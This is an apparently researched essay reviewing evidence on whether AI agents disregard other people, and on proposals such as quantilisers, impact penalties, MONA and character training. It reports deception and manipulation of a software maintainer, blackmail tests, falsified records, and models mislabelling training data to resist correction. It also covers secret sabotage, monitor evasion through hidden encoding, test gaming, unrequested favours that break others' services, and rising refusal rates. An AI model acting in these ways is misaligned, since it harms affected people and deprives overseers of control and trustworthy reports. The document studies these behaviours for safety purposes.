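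In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, then used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look innocent and considered starting again under a new name. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

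Of these cases, this one gives the clearest evidence of an agent using its understanding of people's minds against them. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI had left out an instruction against deception because it assumed that models with safety training didn't need one. The agent's training therefore didn't constrain it strongly enough in this situation.

AISI explains the agent's behaviour as an attempt to finish its challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke out of the intended task when they had everything they needed.

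It is much less clear how little the agent cared about the maintainer. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. An agent that was fairly sure it was in an exercise could have had a normal amount of concern for real people and still done all this, with the same effect on the maintainer.

### Favours that nobody asked for

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied models that break procedure out of helpfulness. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in the same codebase, and each is scored only on its own task. Alice needs a change in a file that only Bob can edit. The rules require her to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer is unavailable. Bob has no instruction to help Alice and earns no points for doing so.

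Bob still did at least one such favour in 58.8% of runs on small artificial projects and in 95% of runs on real ones. In the artificial projects, about half of the favours were volunteered, meaning that Bob acted on a request that Alice had sent only to the reviewer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help.

These agents seem to have given one another little weight, however. With 15 turns to finish its work, the owner of the file did a favour in 86% of tasks, but this fell to 43% with eight turns and zero with four. The agents could still have helped with four turns, because they did so in 87% of tasks when the researchers told them to. An agent that gives others any weight at all will help when helping doesn't interfere with its own work, but these agents stopped helping when it did.

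The researchers included tasks in which the obvious way to do a favour would break a service belonging to an absent team. A safe way to help always existed, but 43.7% of favours in these tasks broke the service. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and as high as 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In most cases, the agents didn't know that the absent team would suffer.

Choudhury and colleagues then ran a test with one model, GPT-6-Luna, in which they showed the agents which earlier edits had broken something for the absent team. The share of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the total number of favours rose. The agents lost no points for the damage, so an agent that gave the absent team no weight would have had no reason to change. The drop therefore suggests that the agents gave that team some weight, but a habit of fixing any reported error would produce the same result.

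The agents also respected a clear rule. When their instructions told them to edit only what their own task required, the favours stopped completely. The ExploitGym agents had clear instructions too, but spent days evading them. One difference is that Bob had nothing to gain by breaking the rule, while the ExploitGym agents believed they could not pass without breaking theirs. A model's good conduct when it has nothing to gain by breaking a rule is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when breaking the rule would improve its score.

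Kindness towards peers also doesn't protect outsiders. METR thinks agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly because they were generally inclined to help the others on the board. They were ruthless towards the company even though they were considerate towards one another, much like the AI that cares only about its owner.

### How much to trust the low rates

Newer models do far better on the original blackmail tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0%, and Anthropic has reported further progress in later system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of the 2025 scenarios with models from several companies. Every model refused to leak secrets to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or gave unfinished answers that were heading towards a refusal.

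However, developers and models have both had time to learn about these scenarios, and *Narration-of-Thought* recommends harder and less public ones. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, on situations built like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Opus 4.5 had not had the same training, which makes its score of zero more impressive.

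In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures. In one scenario, the founder of a failing company asks a model to tidy up files in a way that hides from the investors a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 falsified records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The models that complied served the founder's aims at the investors' expense, as an obedient AI does when its owner is dishonest. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop.

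These numbers don't estimate how often models behave this way in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures. The zeros also don't rule out failures, because a model that falsified records 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 20 runs.

The evidence from outside tests is limited but mostly reassuring. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity there. Lynch and colleagues mention one case in which a volunteer who maintains the plotting library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This case shows that such conduct also happens outside laboratories, but estimating how often would require knowing how many agents had a similar opportunity.

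### One task's score or a lasting goal

An agent can pursue a high score on one task far too aggressively and still have no goals beyond that task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct in the AISI case "genie behavior", which fits an agent that grants a wish by any available means. Such an agent can do serious damage, especially if it runs for days alongside hundreds of others. But only an agent with a goal that outlasts the task has a reason to hide its aims from its trainers, or to behave well this year so that it can seize power next year.

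Within a single task, the two kinds of agent may act identically. The blackmail tests cannot distinguish them, because the prompt supplies the goal and a shutdown would end both the task and any longer plan. The attack on the software project cannot either, since everything the agent did could have served the challenge. The Hugging Face case is slightly more informative, because the agent arranged for information to reach others after it had stopped running, which an agent interested only in its own exercise would not do. But this may have been a habit of collaboration learned in training, and the information was only about passing other tests.

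To tell them apart, researchers need a situation where misconduct doesn't help with the present task but affects something later. Lynch and colleagues created one by asking models to label transcripts. In each transcript, a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance or with an experiment meant to distress AI systems. The correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers also told the models that they would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse such orders.

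Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the instructions said instead that the "compliant" label would be used to discourage behaviour, its error rate was 3.3%. The transcripts and correct answers were the same, so the stated consequence must have changed its answers. This was often explicit in its written reasoning. Other Claude models showed the same pattern, and some still gave false labels when they could decline to answer. Models from other companies did this much less, but the researchers had chosen transcripts involving values that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison isn't fair.

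A less clear-cut example comes from a simulated AI laboratory, where the model learns that it has already objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 acted secretly, and only once, though most of them sometimes interfered and told the team. Gemini said in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test, so it may have been playing the rebellious role that the scenario suggested.

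The labelling experiment is therefore the best evidence here of an aim beyond the task. The models gave false answers to protect people from surveillance and AI systems from distress, an aim that looks nothing like a paperclip maximiser's. They gave others' welfare too much weight to be Machiavellian. But they had no firm rule against deceiving the people they worked for, so giving welfare even more weight would not have made them honest.

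## Limiting how far a system maximises

Good aims did not keep the models that mislabelled transcripts honest, so designers may need another safeguard that works even when a system's objective is wrong. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) treats designing such a safeguard as a separate problem from choosing the right objective. The proposals below restrain the system's pursuit of its objective and leave the objective itself imperfect.

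### Good enough

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected score reaches a set level t, or E[U | a] ≥ t. If t is 15 widgets, running an efficient factory is acceptable, but so is taking over the world. *Aspiration-Based Designs 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that a satisficer "would thus still be happy to maximize". The rule doesn't choose between acceptable actions, so safety depends on how the agent chooses among them.

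In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer that can rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser. In a commenter's example, Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips. A game show tosses a coin and gives her eight if she loses. If she wins, it offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would refuse it and get ten, which would raise her expected total to nine and meet her target.

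The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting anything. And a satisficer that already expects to meet its target doesn't need to change. So Armstrong's argument shows that satisficing allows a system to become a maximiser, and sometimes requires it to, but not that every satisficer will become one.

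### Aiming at a target

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician in Potsdam, leads a project on agents that aim at a target instead of a minimum. He co-wrote *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which gives such an agent several measures and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals. The paper calls this set an aspiration. For example, a shopper might need to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

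The agent uses a model of the world to work out which totals it can still reach after each action. It picks a candidate action by any rule its designers choose, then randomises between that action and others so that the expected totals stay within the aspiration. After each step, it adjusts the aspiration for what remains. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent fulfils any aspiration achievable at the start.

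But an agent can still use harmful means to reach a harmless target. Suppose the headphone agent must earn an average of exactly £3,000 per hundred enquiries. It can do this by describing the product honestly to everyone. It can also do it by telling five customers in six the lie that earns £3,600 per hundred and ignoring the sixth, since five sixths of £3,600 is £3,000.

If the designers thought of it, they could add the number of false statements as another measure and set its target to zero. For harms the designers haven't thought of, Dima and colleagues suggest general safety criteria. One is how unpredictable the agent could make the world from its new position, whether through a fault or on purpose. Another is how far its behaviour departs from a default, such as what people usually do. A lie about headphones hardly makes the world less predictable, so only the second criterion would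 discourage it, and only if the default is honest.

The method also needs an explicit model of the world, and the proofs cover finite worlds in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. *Aspiration-Based Designs 1*, which introduces the project, requires programmers to write the decision procedure by hand. That rules out systems that are one large trained network, as most language models are.

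### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit based on how unusual an action is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the problem with a maximiser that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantiliser, starts from a base distribution D, the probability that a trusted source such as a human trader would take each action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the distribution, and draws at random from those. Apart from a small correction at the cut-off, the probability of an action a is

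D(a) / q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the one with the highest score is also the only one that would cause a catastrophe. A maximiser always picks that plan. A 10% quantiliser picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it picks the catastrophic one 1% of the time. That is ten times the trader's own rate of 0.1%, and a 10% quantiliser cannot make any action more than ten times as likely as it was for the trader.

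*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who draws at random from a big enough heap will probably get a good apple without inspecting any.

The bound also limits the average damage, including damage that nobody listed. If the trader's ordinary behaviour does £1,000 of such damage on average, a 10% quantiliser does at most £10,000 on average. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy gives a better guarantee, provided that whatever the score omits can only make matters worse. The guarantee disappears if the omissions can make the score too low as well as too high.

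Each new choice gives the agent another chance to pick a catastrophic plan. The table gives the probability of at least one catastrophe when the agent faces a new, independent set of 1,000 such plans each time.

| Fraction kept | 1 choice | 10 choices | 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (copies the trader) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |

A 10% quantiliser is more likely than not to have caused a catastrophe after 69 choices, whereas the trader would reach that point after 693. Lowering q to improve the agent's results makes a catastrophe likely even sooner.

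The protection weakens faster when a catastrophe takes several steps. Suppose it takes five, and people take each one independently 1% of the time, so they complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts. If the agent quantilises each step separately and every step scores well, it can take each one 10% of the time and complete the sequence once in 100,000 attempts, which is 100,000 times as often as people do. Choosing whole plans at once would reduce that factor to ten, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so the calculation soon becomes impossible.

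A quantiliser guards against rare disasters, but it can amplify harms that are already common in the base distribution. If human sales staff make false claims 5% of the time and those claims sell headphones, false claims could make up half of the top 10% of actions, ten times their usual share.

Carey tried quantilisers on three simple computer tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the designer wanted a simulated figure to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. The maximising agent leaned and fell over. The quantilisers, which learned from human demonstrations, did better than the maximising agents in all three tasks but somewhat worse than plain imitation in two. In the hopping task, only the strictest quantiliser, at 1%, was much better than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines" therefore overstates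 these results.

### Choosing among a language model's drafts

A pretrained language model is a convenient base distribution because it already produces roughly what people would write. Developers often have a model write N answers and keep the one that another model scores highest, a method called best-of-N. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers the model writes is catastrophic and would get the top score. A set of ten answers will include a catastrophic one about 1% of the time, so best-of-10 carries about the same risk as a 10% quantiliser.

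*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that as N, the number of candidate answers, grows, the true quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls. This happens because the scoring model makes mistakes, and a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that scores well because of one. The paper proves that a broad class of such methods has this pattern. Its remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the strength of selection at which true quality peaks, and in experiments this reduced the problem with little extra computation. However, finding the peak requires knowing the true quality of some answers.

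Another way to hedge is to choose each draft with a probability proportional to exp(β × score). When β is zero, every draft is equally likely. As β grows, selection becomes less soft and gets closer to always choosing the top-scoring draft. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at each choice. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Moderately soft selection added eight or nine percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain.

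Using several scoring models also helps, although *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which this reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of scoring errors. These trials support the idea that milder selection can give better results when the score is unreliable. They are less informative about an agent that earns an accurate score at other people's expense.

### A charge for side effects

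Designers can also subtract a penalty for changing the world. The difficulty is to measure change without listing everything that matters. Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed to measure it by the agent's ability to achieve other goals, in a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent maximises

R(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(wait)|

R(a) is the ordinary reward for action a. Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could achieve some other goal i after that action, and Qᵢ(wait) is how well it could achieve that goal after doing nothing. The other goals can be arbitrary. The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of change.

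Suppose a widget maker earns 10 by running its factory, which changes its other abilities by 1 on average, and 50 by seizing its suppliers, which changes them by 30. With the penalty weight λ at 2, the factory scores 8 and the seizure −10. With λ at 1, they score 9 and 20, so the agent would choose the seizure. To prevent this, the designers have to set λ above about 1.4 before they know what the agent might seize. Disabling an off switch also incurs a large penalty, because an agent that stays on can achieve far more of almost any goal.

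The formula therefore discourages the power-seeking that Bostrom feared. It hardly discourages the headphone agent's lie, because the lie leaves the agent's other abilities almost unchanged. It also penalises a large benefit to other people as much as a large harm if both change what the agent can do by the same amount.

A simpler approach is to penalise a specific harm. Choudhury and colleagues tested this on agents that do each other unrequested favours, some of which break a service belonging to an absent team. Penalising such damage reduced the share of harmful favours in the risky tasks from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also did fewer favours, in 70.5% of cases instead of 77.5%, and those who needed help finished their own work 7 percentage points less often. Telling the agents which edits had caused damage reduced harm slightly more and didn't make them less helpful.

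### Several objectives and firm rules

Peter Vamplew and colleagues have argued that designers should keep objectives separate instead of adding them into one number with fixed weights. One way to do this is to give each objective diminishing returns. In the earlier example, an agent that maximised x + 0.9y gave everything to x, while one that maximised √x + 0.9√y divided its ten units almost evenly.

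This protects only the objectives on the list. If people also need a third good, z, an agent that maximises √x + √y still allocates nothing to z. The true value of that division, √x + √y + √z, is about 4.47, compared with 5.48 for an equal three-way split.

Another way is to maximise one objective while keeping the others above a minimum. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does this for language models with SITAlign, which works while the model writes its answer and requires no further training. A shop could ask for the most persuasive sales pitch with an honesty score of at least 0.9. The pitch would probably score very close to 0.9, and some pitches would pass only because the score overstated their honesty.

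A side constraint goes further, because the agent maximises E[U | a] only among the permitted actions. Agents find gaps in their rules, and risk is a further difficulty. Almost every action could lead to a forbidden result; any delivery van, for example, might hit somebody. A rule that allows no risk would therefore stop the agent from doing almost anything. A rule that allows a 0.1% risk per action permits a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent actions.

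Limiting the average amount of harm is no better, because a plan that always injures one person has the same average as a plan with a 1% chance of injuring 100. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2025) instead trains agents to keep harm below a limit with a chosen high probability. These agents met the limits and earned more reward than agents trained by competing methods. But a limit that has to hold 95% of the time would still allow the plan with a 1% chance of injuring 100 people, since nobody is hurt the other 99% of the time.

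Constraints are most dependable when they concern the agent's own actions, such as a rule against deliberately making false statements. But a rule written in a prompt is just one influence among many on a trained network, and it did not restrain the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A true side constraint requires either something outside the network that blocks the action, or training that makes the model refuse even when refusing means achieving less of its objective.

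### Leaving the objective uncertain

Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, in which the AI tries to satisfy a person's objective without knowing for certain what it is. They call this an assistance game. The AI keeps a probability for each objective θ that the person might have, learns from what the person does, and maximises

Σ P(θ | the person's behaviour) × E[U_θ | a]

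Suppose the AI estimates that a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 100 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −100. Acting at once has an expected value of 40. If the AI asks first, and the person always approves good plans and stops bad ones, the expected value is 70. The AI therefore has a reason to ask, and to let the person switch it off.

This reason weakens if the person makes mistakes. If they judge wrongly 20% of the time, asking is worth 50, and at 30% it is worth 40, the same as acting at once. In this example, the AI defers only when the person's error rate is lower than the chance that its own judgement is wrong. An AI that is 99% sure of itself would overrule someone who errs 2% of the time. Overruling them is fine if the AI's confidence is justified. But if its designers left the person's real objective off the list of possibilities, the AI may become confident of the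 wrong one and stop deferring to the person.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that the usual training on human ratings discourages this sort of uncertainty, because it rewards a good single reply over a clarifying question. The paper tests an assistant in Minecraft, a building game, where it must help a person build a house without being told the design. A standard reinforcement learning method could easily build a house whose design it knew but was little help with an unknown one. The paper's own method, which extends AlphaZero and is not a language model, was better suited to the task. It predicts the person's goal and next actions, then plans ahead.

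An assistant of this kind gives weight to the person it serves, so it isn't Machiavellian towards that person. It may still be Machiavellian towards everyone else if the person it serves does not care about them.

### Short horizons

Many harmful plans pay off only after several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to stop training from teaching such plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the reward that follows it, now and later:

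r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the weight on reward one step later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces everything after the first term:

r₁ + approval₁

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made before anyone sees the results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones built from steps the overseer thinks are sensible. It gains nothing in training by preparing a trick for a later step.

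The researchers tested this on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

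With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, then based its decision on that tone. With MONA, the model decided about as well as it could without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. Both versions had the same monitor and the same rewards for each step.

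In another experiment, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that bad code passed. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward but better code, judged by tests the model hadn't written. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

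MONA fails if the approval depends on actual outcomes. When the researchers based the approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to signal nationality to the copy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces part of the work in a simple grid world, describes MONA as coming closer to ordinary reinforcement learning the more the approval depends on outcomes.

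MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes one step. The headphone agent's lie is a single sentence, so MONA would discourage it only if the overseer recognised it as a lie. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and don't recommend MONA for today's systems because people can often still detect their tricks.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a short horizon with a locked room. The agent maximises only its reward in the current episode. An operator sits in the room with the computer, gives the rewards, and ends the episode by opening the door to leave. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the last reward has arrived, so taking over the world would not increase its reward.

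This works only if the agent believes that reward stops when the door opens. Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour theories of the world that need little computer memory, and assume that any accurate theory in which outside events affect the agent's reward needs more. Under that assumption, they prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human would. They also prove that it eventually has no ambitions outside the room, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty on memory grows. They give only informal reasons to expect safety before then. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it requires an impossible amount of computation.

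Even if everything works and the agent is unambitious, it gives the operator's welfare no weight. It would offer a convincing answer over a correct one if both earned the same reward and the convincing one were easier. Cohen and colleagues reply that a team can survive such deceptions and learn from them, for instance by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its previous answer. They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator rewards it, but the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. But he would have to recognise what to avoid doing, which might be hard if the agent is much cleverer than he is.

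### Competitors, helpers and indifference

A common objection to all of these methods is that a restrained system will lose to an unrestrained one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a version of this objection to agents that simply optimise less. It argues that such agents plan and act less well at everything, including harmless work, so the method probably isn't worth the lost performance. The paper is more favourable to short horizons, which needn't reduce performance on short tasks. But short horizons would rule out some brilliant long-term plans. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's Move 37, which expert players at first took for a blunder.

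The trials on language models suggest that how much developers lose by restraining a system depends on how well the score measures what they want. When the score was misleading, as with the easy programming tests or a large pool of drafts, restraint improved the result developers actually wanted, so they have a selfish reason to adopt it. The headphone agent's lie, however, really does bring in £600 more for every hundred enquiries, and the customers bear the loss. A shop that restrains its agent gives up that money, so it may need a law or the fear of lawsuits to make it do so.

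Restrained systems might also build unrestrained ones. An agent that wants only 15 widgets could write a program that maximises widgets and leave it running, because the agent stops caring once it expects 15. A quantiliser does this at most 1/q times as often as people do, but people often write optimising software. Heitzig's project acknowledges that "do not maximise" would need a companion rule against causing others to maximise, and leaves that problem for later. Weaker optimisation also does not by itself remove the tendency to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the earlier counting argument about optimal agents to a wider class of decision rules, including quantilisers.

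The main objection is that a restrained agent can still be indifferent to everyone. It may do less harm, but it has no reason of its own to avoid the harm that the restraint permits. Restraint can still make a little concern for others more effective, because an agent that gains less by manipulating people needs less concern for them to stay honest. But a maximiser with an other-regarding weight of zero would manipulate them for any gain, however small.

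## Making the system care about others

Another family of proposals would change the system's objective to include people's welfare or their choices, rather than restrain a system that is indifferent to them. Most of these are philosophies or design sketches. Developers have trained and tested only the simplest kind, in which they reward a language model for behaving well and hope that good behaviour becomes its character.

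### Care as the driver of intelligence

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) comes close to claiming that caring about others makes an agent more intelligent. If that were true, companies competing to build more intelligent machines would end up with kinder ones. The paper defines stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its best one, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify stress and seek relief from it. It then compares agents of any kind by the largest goals they can pursue in space and time, which it calls their cognitive light cones. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar around it. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months, while people care about what happens after they die.

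On this account, an agent that starts to respond to other beings' stress as well as its own has larger goals and so becomes more intelligent. The biological model is a pair of cells joined by a channel called a gap junction. When one cell is injured, a chemical signal passes straight into its neighbour. Nothing in the signal marks whose injury it was, so both cells respond as if the injury were their own. Doctor and colleagues say the cells are no less selfish than before but now serve a larger self.

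The largest possible goal of this kind is the vow of the bodhisattva, a figure in Mahayana Buddhism: "for the sake of all sentient life, I shall achieve awakening". The vow extends care to every being at every time, and Doctor and colleagues recommend it as a design principle for AI. They also suggest that pursuing knowledge for its own sake is too passive to produce superintelligence, which may require care. If they are right, a Machiavellian maximiser's narrow concern would limit its intelligence.

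They consider two rivals to the bodhisattva. One is a tyrant who vows to subjugate everyone for his own pleasure. They argue that he needs to understand much less than the bodhisattva does, because one person's wants are limited and rather predictable. The other is Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, who wants nothing for himself except that no being ever awaken. They reply that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, which takes less measuring and changing than endless improvement.

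The reply about Māra is weak. If billions of resourceful beings are trying to awaken, he has to anticipate every new attempt. A paperclip maximiser that plans to fill the universe for ever also has an enormous light cone. The definition of care covers anything an agent spends effort on, so wide care in this sense needn't involve any concern for others. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, uses "care" almost as broadly and accepts that drug cartels therefore care about their operations as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does about its own.

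Another problem is that stress is defined as the gap between how things are and how someone wants them to be. That gap closes if things improve, but also if the person stops wanting anything or stops existing. The bodhisattva, who wants beings to flourish, would reject the last two ways of closing it, but a machine told to minimise total stress might use them.

Doctor and colleagues offer a philosophy with some suggestions for engineers, but they didn't build or test anything. Part of the philosophy is surely right, because an agent that wants to relieve others' suffering has a reason to understand them in detail. But the headphone agent, which doesn't care about its customers at all, also has a reason to understand them in detail.

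### Copying the drives that make people kind

Byrnes expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default and has spent years working on how to prevent this. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that a team has built an AI that learns and plans like a human brain, but it lies and cheats, so the team asks him what reward to give it instead. He starts from the social drives that he thinks evolution built into people.

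One human drive is Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Another is Approval Reward, the drive behind pride and shame. People also have hostile versions of both, which make them enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights. Byrnes would leave the hostile versions out of an AI, since it can stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victims.

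Byrnes thinks that sympathy, which seems to be what the headphone agent lacks, would be disastrous on its own. An AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap them to tables and put them on heroin drips, or replace them with matter arranged to feel as much bliss as possible. He relies on Approval Reward to prevent this because it leads people to take pride in being honest and respecting what others want.

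The two drives have to be in balance. Byrnes argues that a workable balance must exist, because overwhelming sympathy would produce a ruthless maximiser of bliss and negligible sympathy would have no effect, so some strength in between should influence the AI without overriding everything else. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting. It may also change as the AI grows more powerful and meets larger temptations.

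He worries about several other failures. The AI might draw its moral circle in the wrong place and ignore people as people ignore bacteria, or spend a fortune on the welfare of teddy bears. It might respect social norms while slowly shifting them towards the future its sympathy leads it to prefer. And people may be honest mainly because there is always some chance of getting caught. If so, an AI would have no reason to be honest when it was certain of getting away with a lie.

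Byrnes wavers on this last worry. When he feels tempted to lie, he pictures being caught. But lying bothers him even when the other person wouldn't mind, while annoying someone with an opinion he is sure of hardly bothers him. He concludes that he is protecting his picture of himself as an honest person, and that motives like this can survive a great imbalance of power if they form in the right way. This is one man's introspection, and he has never had the power of a superintelligence, but it distinguishes being honest for fear of being caught from being honest to protect a self-image, which look alike from outside.

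How such pride forms therefore matters a great deal. In Byrnes's example, a man called Bob becomes a proud wine expert. His pride may come from having friends who admire wine experts. Or he may love wine, come to admire others who know about it, and end up proud of being like them. An AI whose pride formed the first way would learn what its supervisors approve of, and Byrnes thinks it would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He prefers the second way, which starts from a desire. An AI that hated being confused and loved understanding things might come to take pride in telling the truth, as he believes he did.

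Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study the dangers of superintelligence, tell people what it found whether or not they liked it, and leave them to decide. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives even less. The design is a sketch with essential parts missing. He doesn't yet know how to make the AI's reward respond to the right human emotions, and he is still unsure how loving a subject turns into being proud of it.

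### Training a good character

Language models have already learned from many examples of decent people, so developers can try to bring out a good character without building one from drives. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. Further training then rewards answers that an AI judges to follow those principles. Later work found that the single principle "do what's best for humanity" could partly replace a list of specific rules. Character training goes further by describing a whole personality. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues showed that this can make a model less likely to resort to blackmail.

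Those experiments used documents, but *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used reward, which many people regard as the source of the problem. The OpenAI researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, treatment that would still look fair if the parties swapped places, and protecting the weaker side when power is unequal. They had a language model write conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 fields such as medicine, law and business, with a list of what a good reply should do and avoid. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and a comparison model got the same amount of training without them.

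The average score on new conversations testing seven of the traits rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model with the extra training also did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had built, or that OpenAI had built for other purposes. These 44 included MACHIAVELLI, the collection of text adventures. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The model did at least as well as the comparison model in science, mathematics and programming, so the training did not obviously reduce its ability.

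Two further experiments help explain the improvement. In one, the researchers used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible programming tasks, for instance, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the other, they kept the varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, and the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. So the model learned from being rewarded for good conduct, and reading about moral dilemmas was not enough.

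This is the reverse of MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that a model which learns to cheat at programming starts to misbehave elsewhere. It counts against any simple claim that reinforcement learning makes language models ruthless. What a model is rewarded for seems to matter more than how much reward it gets, at least at the amounts tried here.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that good conduct partly reflects a single trait, somewhat as the psychologists who proposed the Dark Factor think bad conduct does. They compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests and found that one common factor explained 28% of the variation in scores, compared with the 15% to 21% that shuffled scores would usually give. But the average correlation between two tests was only about 0.11, so a model's good result on one test is very little evidence of how it will do on another.

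#### Refusing, or behaving better?

The trained model also refused more often than the comparison model. On tests of conduct, it refused wholly or partly in 23.9% of cases, compared with 13.2%. In everyday conversation, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. To check whether refusals explained the improvement, the researchers compared only the cases both models had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11.

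The gains behind that average varied widely. Seven of the 20 tests measure the traits the model was trained on, and the gain on those was about 0.20, compared with about 0.06 on the other 13. On the test for scheming it was 0.002, and on a test for deception in the model's written reasoning it was slightly negative. These results suggest that, on deception, the model mostly learned to decline the task and became little more honest when it went ahead. The improvement still has some value, because refusing can be the right response to an invitation to scheme.

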